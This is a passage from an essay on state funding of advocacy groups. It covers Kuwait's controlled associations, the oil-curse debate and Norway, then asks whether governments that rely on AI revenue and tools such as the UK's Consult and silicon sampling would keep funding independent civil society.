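Kuwaiti law limits what groups may demand by banning them from "interfering with politics", a phrase it does not define. Groups still campaign over legislation, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Kuwait Philanthropy Law Report* (2023). A committee representing 74 of them objected to a bill that would have limited board members' terms and let the government dissolve a group in the "interest of the public". It is still unsettled whether such lobbying counts as interfering with politics, so groups that do it risk being shut down.

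Groups take less risk when they ask for something the ruler already wants. Licensed women's groups in Kuwait were among those that campaigned for women's right to vote. The emir tried to grant it by decree in 1999, but the elected parliament refused, and women gained the vote in 2005. MERIP's *Women's Organizations in Kuwait* (1996) argued that these groups were the only legitimate outlet for women's public activity and that, on the whole, they had held back a feminist movement.

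Groups that challenged the government fared worse. In the 1970s Arab nationalists and leftists led the opposition in Kuwait's parliament and controlled many professional associations. When the government suspended parliament in 1976, it also removed the elected boards of many of these associations, and it encouraged Islamic groups partly to weaken its secular opponents. A 2015 case contradicts ICNL's view that the government had since stopped using the ban on politics against associations. After leaked documents implicated officials in large-scale corruption, the Kuwait Transparency Society called on the courts, the cabinet and civil society to act. *Kuwait: Authorities Dissolve Transparency Society* reports that the ministry invoked the ban, gave the board three days to hand over its property and papers, and appointed five replacements.

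Freedom House (2009), an American organization that monitors political rights, judged that Kuwait's state-funded associations had influenced society more than many of its political groups. Formal parties are illegal there, so a teachers' or economists' association may be one of the few places where people can organize openly.

That space has narrowed. The emir suspended parliament again in May 2024, which left associations with no elected legislators to lobby. In April 2025 the government halted all charitable fundraising after discovering unauthorized campaigns, according to Kuwait Times' *Kuwait introduces new rules for licensing and dissolving charities*. In April 2026 it dissolved six organizations after reviewing their administrative and financial reports. It dissolved three more in June, which Arab Times' *Three dormant, violating charities dissolved* (2026) described as inactive. Closing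 a dormant charity is ordinary regulation in most countries, so these closures are weak evidence of political punishment.

Bahrain has similar rules. Its *Law of Associations, Social and Cultural Clubs* (1989) requires officials to register associations and help those that meet its conditions, and forbids aims such as undermining the well-being of the state or the government.

Authoritarian governments of all kinds license and close associations, so oil does not explain all of this control. Ethiopia had no oil wealth when its 2009 law eliminated most of its human rights groups. Kuwait's government could also fund associations, because oil gave it the money to do so without taxing anyone who might object.

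### Is there an oil curse?

If oil does not harm democracy, the Gulf's treatment of its associations may reflect older traditions of rule. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published the best-known argument that oil does not harm democracy. Using data going back to 1800, they examined how individual countries changed as their resource income rose and fell. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. Ross's result had already disappeared in this kind of comparison.

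Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They conceded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of it. This reply fits Beblawi's theory that oil matters because the government receives the money. It also limits the claim to a few decades and to whether autocracies become democratic.

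Later work has not settled the dispute. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy or civil liberties. Ahmed's *Buying Quiescence* (2023) studied 153 autocracies between 1971 and 2016 and found no link between reliance on resource income and mass mobilization for democracy. This counts against the idea that oil money keeps people quiet, though governments could still use the money to survive protests. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), links oil to some types of corruption and to violent conflict, but on democracy it makes the narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. None of these studies counted associations or traced their funding.

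### Norway

Norway was the sixteenth most oil-reliant state on Ross's list, just ahead of Iran, and he saw no sign that oil had harmed its democracy. The surveys of Norway's national voluntary organizations showed that public money supplied a growing share of their income long after the country began exporting oil. Some of this money goes to opponents of the oil industry. In 2016, Nature and Youth, an environmental organization that gets state operating grants, joined Greenpeace in suing the government over Arctic drilling licenses, and they lost in the Supreme Court in 2020.

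The usual reply is that Norway's groups were already strong when drillers made the first big oil find in 1969. Its governments had answered to parliament since 1884, its main trade union federation dated from 1899, and all adults could vote by 1913. By the time of the find, a minister who cut off the unions or the farmers would have faced them at the next election. Norway was also already fairly rich, and Ross estimates that oil lowers a country's democracy score less when incomes are higher. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per person were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

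Kuwait's merchants were also organized before oil, but that did not protect their influence. The ruler depended on the customs duties they paid, and in 1938 they pushed him into accepting an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. The merchants' power had come largely from the ruler's need for their money, and it faded when that need ended. Besides being organized, Norwegian unions and parties had votes and legal rights, which oil did not take away.

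Norway also never became a rentier state in Beblawi's sense. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes, and since 1996 the government has saved much of its oil income in a fund invested abroad and spent a small share of the fund each year. Norway is therefore good evidence that oil wealth does not have to end public funding of critics, but because its government still needs its taxpayers, it is much weaker evidence about governments that no longer do.

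### Why fund tame groups at all?

Associations can be useful to a government with oil money because they provide services, give officials somebody to consult, and can satisfy foreigners. In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, governments, companies and civil-society groups jointly oversee the reporting of oil and mining revenue, so a member government needs groups to fill the civil-society seats. *The global participation backlash* (Dupuy 2017) reports that many resource-rich countries have restricted such groups by law, and that one result was that organizations friendly to the government were appointed. Azerbaijan, an oil exporter, created a council in 2007 to give state grants to nonprofits and later made it much harder for them to take foreign money. The initiative suspended Azerbaijan in 2017 over its treatment of civil society, and Azerbaijan withdrew.

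These cases give little support to the prediction that a government will stop funding groups once it no longer needs its people's taxes. They fit better with the prediction that it will keep funding them and decide which demands are acceptable. "Tame" is a little too strong a word for Kuwait's funded groups, which have lobbied and sometimes criticized officials, though they knew a minister could replace their boards. The evidence comes mostly from one small country, which had an elected parliament for much of this period and was freer than its neighbors, and a richer or more frightened ruler might not bother with associations.

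Oil income can also fall, and then a government may need its people again. A study that Ross cites found that pressure for political representation grew in Jordan in the 1980s when foreign aid and money from workers abroad dropped. Breyel and Grigoriadis (2016), in *Foreign agents?*, argue that citizens' ability to threaten a dictator depends on how densely organized they are, and that regime change becomes likely when the oil price falls. A ruler who expects this has a reason to keep independent groups weak while he still has the money to do so.

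## Whether a state that depends on AI would still pay for organized human voice

Oil gave Kuwait's rulers an income that did not depend on the merchants who had once funded the government. Several writers think artificial intelligence could do the same for governments everywhere, and more thoroughly, because AI could replace people's work as well as their taxes. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so nobody can observe how such a government would treat advocacy groups. Direct evidence covers some tools that might replace these groups and the human participation in AI policy that governments now fund. Beyond that, there is only the analogy with oil states and speculation.

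### Why states need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people largely because states need them. People influence a state openly by voting, and implicitly because it cannot run without their labor, taxes and cooperation. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that ruins its workers loses revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it. If AI does most of the work in the economy, the army and the civil service, a government loses much less by ignoring its people.

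In the milder version of the scenario, people still vote and may live well, but public consultations and protests become less effective because the state needs less cooperation and can predict resistance. In the extreme version, the state treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine begin with the example of oil. They write that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can remove those organizations from power. AI would weaken the financial reason as governments came to rely on taxing AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the corporate tax share to approach those oil shares.

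The second reason helps explain why some oil-rich autocracies treat their people far better than others. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generosity of some rulers, such as Oman's, to the threat of revolt. They expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that threat, which would leave democracy as people's main protection.

The paper *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The mistake matters because these countries show that a state can give its people a comfortable living but very little say in government.

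Sharing out the money from AI could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a state pays everyone an income from AI taxes, it gains economic power over people as they lose economic power over it. The state would probably gain similar power over advocacy groups, because if few people earned wages, few groups could support themselves on dues, and the remaining patrons would be the government and whoever owned the AI.

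Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios each change reinforces the next and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize for and against AI, perhaps with serious conflict, well before it has made them unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it, because companies that gained from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but fewer to think that the resisters would win. The objection does suggest that advocates should seek legal protection while governments still need workers.

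The oil analogy is also disputed. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil did not cause Guyana's recent democratic decline. Applying the argument to advocacy grants requires a further inference, because governments pay for advocacy for six main reasons and AI would not affect them all equally.

### Machines that read the public's letters

Governments fund groups partly for information, and AI has already begun to supply some of it. British departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Sorting the responses to a single consultation by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Incubator, a government unit, built a tool called Consult to do it faster. Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of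 common themes, which officials can edit. A language model then matches each answer to the themes, and officials see how often each theme came up.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the unit's own report, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It scored each answer by how well Consult's themes matched a human reviewer's. If the reviewer found three themes and Consult found only two of them, the answer scored 0.8. The average was 0.76, compared with 0.81 between two human reviewers in an earlier test. The reviewers' corrections barely changed the ranking of the themes.

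Consult did much worse with points not on its list. Reviewers marked 793 answers as raising something else, while Consult marked only 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they also removed Consult's label saying the person had given no reason. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or general complaints, and most of the missing themes were on a longer list that Consult had shortened, so engineers can probably fix much of this. But a complaint that nobody expected is often the most useful thing an outside group can tell an official.

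The savings are large. In a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government has said it will soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. By July 2026 departments were on a waiting list, and the government promised a full rollout in 2027, according to its *Consult* (2026) page.

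A tool like this makes it easier for officials to hear from individuals, so they have less need for groups to collect opinions. It has not yet replaced the groups. In the water review, staff still read the responses from "stakeholders", usually organizations, closely by hand. Counting themes also favors messages sent in large numbers. A tool that ranks themes by frequency would have ranked the message on the preprinted postcards first in Britain's 2008 tobacco consultation.

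### Machines that guess what the public thinks

Consult still needs people to write in, but researchers have tried asking a language model to answer a survey as if it were, for example, a woman in her thirties with a certain income. They call this silicon sampling, and companies and pollsters have shown interest because it costs little.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which researchers interviewed people and built a simulation of each one. The simulations predicted people's answers to a long-running American survey 83 percent as accurately as the people themselves repeated them two weeks later. Simulations based only on demographic facts reached 74 percent, so the more accurate method requires interviewing people first.

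Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o-mini's predictions with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions. The model was small and already old. When it answered as individual members of a group, such as conservative white women, it made the group look far more uniform than it was. It usually did better when the researchers asked it to estimate how the group's answers would divide.

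Accuracy also varies among groups. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that models represent minorities less accurately. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore that found simulated opinion more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

A simulated public can match the percentage of real people who give each answer and still include no one who resembles some of those people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this using two American surveys of 100 questions each. They measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from that of the nearest simulated person, and found the distance within which 95 percent of real people had a simulated match. They then divided it by the same figure for matches with other real people. A score of 1 would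 mean that the simulated public covered real people as well as a second human sample would.

The six models tested scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude method that drew each answer separately, using only the real percentages for each question, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. Those percentages gave it an advantage over the models. Stronger models sometimes matched or beat the crude method, but none did as well as a standard statistical model that also captured which answers tend to go together.

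Simulations are currently most likely to miss people with unusual combinations of views, such as a religious conservative who wants higher welfare payments, though newer models may close this gap. An official is unlikely to guess that such people exist, but a group that has them as members can tell the official about them.

### What a simulated public cannot do

Suppose a future model could predict exactly how a town's disabled residents would answer any question. A minister could learn that 80 percent of them opposed closing their day center and close it anyway, in which case the residents would have gained nothing from her knowing their views.

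An organized group can create legal and political problems for officials who ignore people. Welfare recipients beat Alabama in the Supreme Court, and angry retirees made Congress repeal most of a Medicare law. A group can also bargain. A union that accepts a compromise can tell its members to go back to work, but an AI model can only predict that they would. Finally, a group can withdraw its support, which is a threat only because officials want that support.

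Officials also control what they ask a simulation and whether anyone else sees the answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that someone could present synthetic responses as "genuine public opinion". If a minister did this, the simulation would have no members who could contradict her, as an advocacy group's members might.

An AI system could instead work for the people it represents. Kulveit and colleagues propose "AI delegates" that would advocate for people and keep pace with other AI systems. Drago and Laine's "digital advocates" would let policymakers assess a population's opinions, which is closer to polling. Whom such a system helps depends on who instructs it. A delegate that drafts court papers for a tenants' association makes the association stronger, but a housing ministry that runs its own can use it to identify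 tenants who are likely to sue.

### Legitimacy and the AI Act's forum

AI does less to weaken legitimacy as a reason for governments to fund advocacy, because people don't take part when their views are simulated. A government that no longer needed its people might even value the appearance of their consent more, but it could get that appearance by holding a meeting that had no effect on its decisions.

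The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, shows that groups can have a guaranteed role without having influence. Article 67 creates an Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, where national governments are represented. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 35 organizations and researchers complained in April 2026 that the Commission had set no clear timetable for appointing the forum. They called it the only formal way for civil society to take part in carrying out the Act.

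The European Commission appointed the Forum's members to two-year terms on June 1, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It chose 174 from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry. The selection took nine months after applications closed. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* points out that in the meantime the Commission worked on important guidelines without the Forum's advice. The law required the Commission to create the Forum but did not ensure that members were appointed in time to advise on those guidelines.

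Some reformers would have governments seek legitimacy without organized groups. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery. The lottery would keep officials from favoring their friends, as they are often accused of doing with grants. But an assembly usually disbands after it reports, so its members have no office or staff to help them object if the government ignores them.

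### Budgets and programs

An agency that funds a group often hopes the group will defend its budget. As long as elected legislators set budgets, the agency needs support from people who can vote. AI can write a million letters to Congress, but legislators who suspect that AI is writing their mail will probably pay less attention to it. An organization that can bring real members to a hearing might then become more valuable. This is speculation, but it follows from the reason legislators read letters.

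George McDowell points out that clients must know which agency to thank. If people get most of their public services through a single government chatbot, they may not know whether the aging office or the health department arranged their lunch. An agency would then gain less from organizing them.

AI is more likely to replace the help that groups give in running programs. An association of local agencies trains staff, spreads good practice and drafts model rules, and language models can do some of this cheaply. In Britain, an AI tool called Redbox helped up to 5,330 officials summarize documents and draft briefing notes, and the government is developing other tools for planning and probation. All of this is office work. Software on an official's computer cannot replace a volunteer who visits a nursing home and notices that a resident is frightened, although robots and sensors might eventually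 do part of that job.

A government may also pay groups to provide services without paying them to advocate. A contract for 10,000 home visits, for example, need not fund criticism of nursing home inspectors. A continuing need for services therefore does not by itself protect the groups' freedom to speak.

### Keeping the balance in AI standards

Governments sometimes fund weaker groups as a counterweight to stronger lobbies, and AI may give them more reason to. AI lowers the cost of a campaign but does not end the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, a campaign for bus passengers cost $500,000 and each passenger stood to gain $50. AI would have to cut the cost more than 10,000-fold, to below $50, before a single passenger would gain by paying for all of it. Until then, someone still has to collect money from passengers who don't know each other. The five bus companies can also use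 the same AI.

The EU already supports a counterweight in AI policy. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as managing risks, and technical standards spell out how a company can meet them. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards. In questions to the European Commission (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory said it had identified 143 participants in the committee, with more than half from companies or consultancies, 16 percent from universities and 9 percent (about 13 people) from civil society. The Commission replied that several civil-society organizations took part and that its own officials were following the work closely.

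A 2012 EU regulation makes certain organizations eligible for EU money to take part in setting standards. They include ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* says the standards bodies want them because the expertise needed to represent such interests is "often weak or absent" at the national level. Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had the right to submit opinions on draft standards, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

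ETUC has worked on two of the AI standards, one on managing risk and one on quality control. Its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, and lists ANEC, ETUC, SBS and a few other nonprofits as civil society's representatives.

Public money has not covered all of this work. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, the European AI & Society Fund, a private foundation fund, paid for a task force of nine consumer experts on AI. The fund also helped ANEC recruit the expert who represented it when the committee began. In the fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, the two ANEC representatives said that civil society had far fewer resources and less technical knowledge than industry. ANEC had a recognized place in standard-setting before the AI Act, but it needed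 a second patron to make full use of it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has suggested making more kinds of organizations eligible for EU support, giving more grants to individual experts, or funding a central office to help civil society take part. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the European consumer federation, asked for public funding for representatives at the national level too.

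### Social peace without protesters

Officials and foundations funded groups in the 1960s partly to keep anger off the streets. This motive depends on people being able to cause trouble, and it may be the one that powerful AI could weaken most. If a government can identify a protest's organizers in advance and does not need human police to stop it, it has less reason to pay for a peaceful alternative. Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously, as do Drago and Laine. No government has gone nearly that far, so it remains speculation.

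*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI systems cross borders and do not fear punishment as people do. These states would also have more unemployed and disaffected citizens. Such a government might want more organizations through which people could complain safely. It would probably prefer ones it could supervise, as Kuwait's government did.

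### Why the money might continue

Elections are the best reason to expect that some governments would keep paying. A vote counts the same whether the voter pays taxes or lives on a public income, and a party that needs her vote may want to fund groups she trusts. Drago and Laine think a stable, effective democracy could override the economic incentives they describe. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think a state that needs its people less would also lose less by taking away their political rights. Norway's record cannot settle the disagreement, because its government still taxes its people's work.

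Laws also slow governments that want to withdraw support for advocacy. Area agencies on aging must advocate as long as the Older Americans Act requires it, and the law protected community action from Richard Nixon. The EU's treaty duty of dialogue is weaker protection because it comes without money. But legislators can repeal a statute, and officials can obey one halfheartedly, as the late start of the Advisory Forum suggests.

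A state is also unlikely to act as a single actor. Members of the European Parliament wanted Finance Watch because they were hearing too much from banks, and departments have long used outside groups against each other. Such rivalries would continue even if revenue from AI funded the whole government, provided that different parties and institutions still had real power. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that one way to prevent extreme concentration of power would be to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislature that could check a ministry's work might also want outside groups to tell it what to examine.

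Cost would hardly be an obstacle. LobbyControl puts LIFE's operating grants at about €15.6 million a year, which is about one euro in every 12,000 of the EU's annual budget of roughly €190 billion. Operating grants for NGOs in all fields, at €87 million a year, would take about one euro in 2,200. If AI made governments much richer, these shares could become even smaller.

Governments have seldom cut off advocates mainly to save money. Canada's 2006 ban on paying for advocacy saved nothing, because the grant fund stayed open for other work. Members of the European Parliament who want to end or restrict the LIFE grants object to the lobbying much more than to the cost. For a minister, the main drawback of a grant is the criticism it makes possible, which a bigger budget does not reduce.

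### Paying only for harmless voice

A rich government that disliked criticism could keep funding groups that provide services, sit on advisory bodies and praise it, while excluding those that sue. Its total spending on civil society might even rise. This seems more likely than a complete end to funding, judging by the oil states and by the many democratic governments that have kept grants but narrowed what groups may do with them. However, those governments needed their people in ways an AI-dependent state might not, so the comparison may not hold.

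Ending grants for advocacy and funding only agreeable groups would look very different in a budget, but could feel similar to a group with a grievance. When a government stops paying, its critics at least know they have lost its support and can look for another patron, if any are left. A government that funds only agreeable groups can also cite them as proof that it listens. AI could make these groups easier to select by helping officials predict which applicants would cause trouble. There is no evidence that any grant office has used AI this way, but the applications and public statements it would need are already on file.

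How a government treats a group after a conflict shows more about whether it is paying for independent advocacy than its total spending does. Alcohol Concern lost its grant and Kuwait's Transparency Society lost its board, while Norway's Nature and Youth sued the government and still gets state money.
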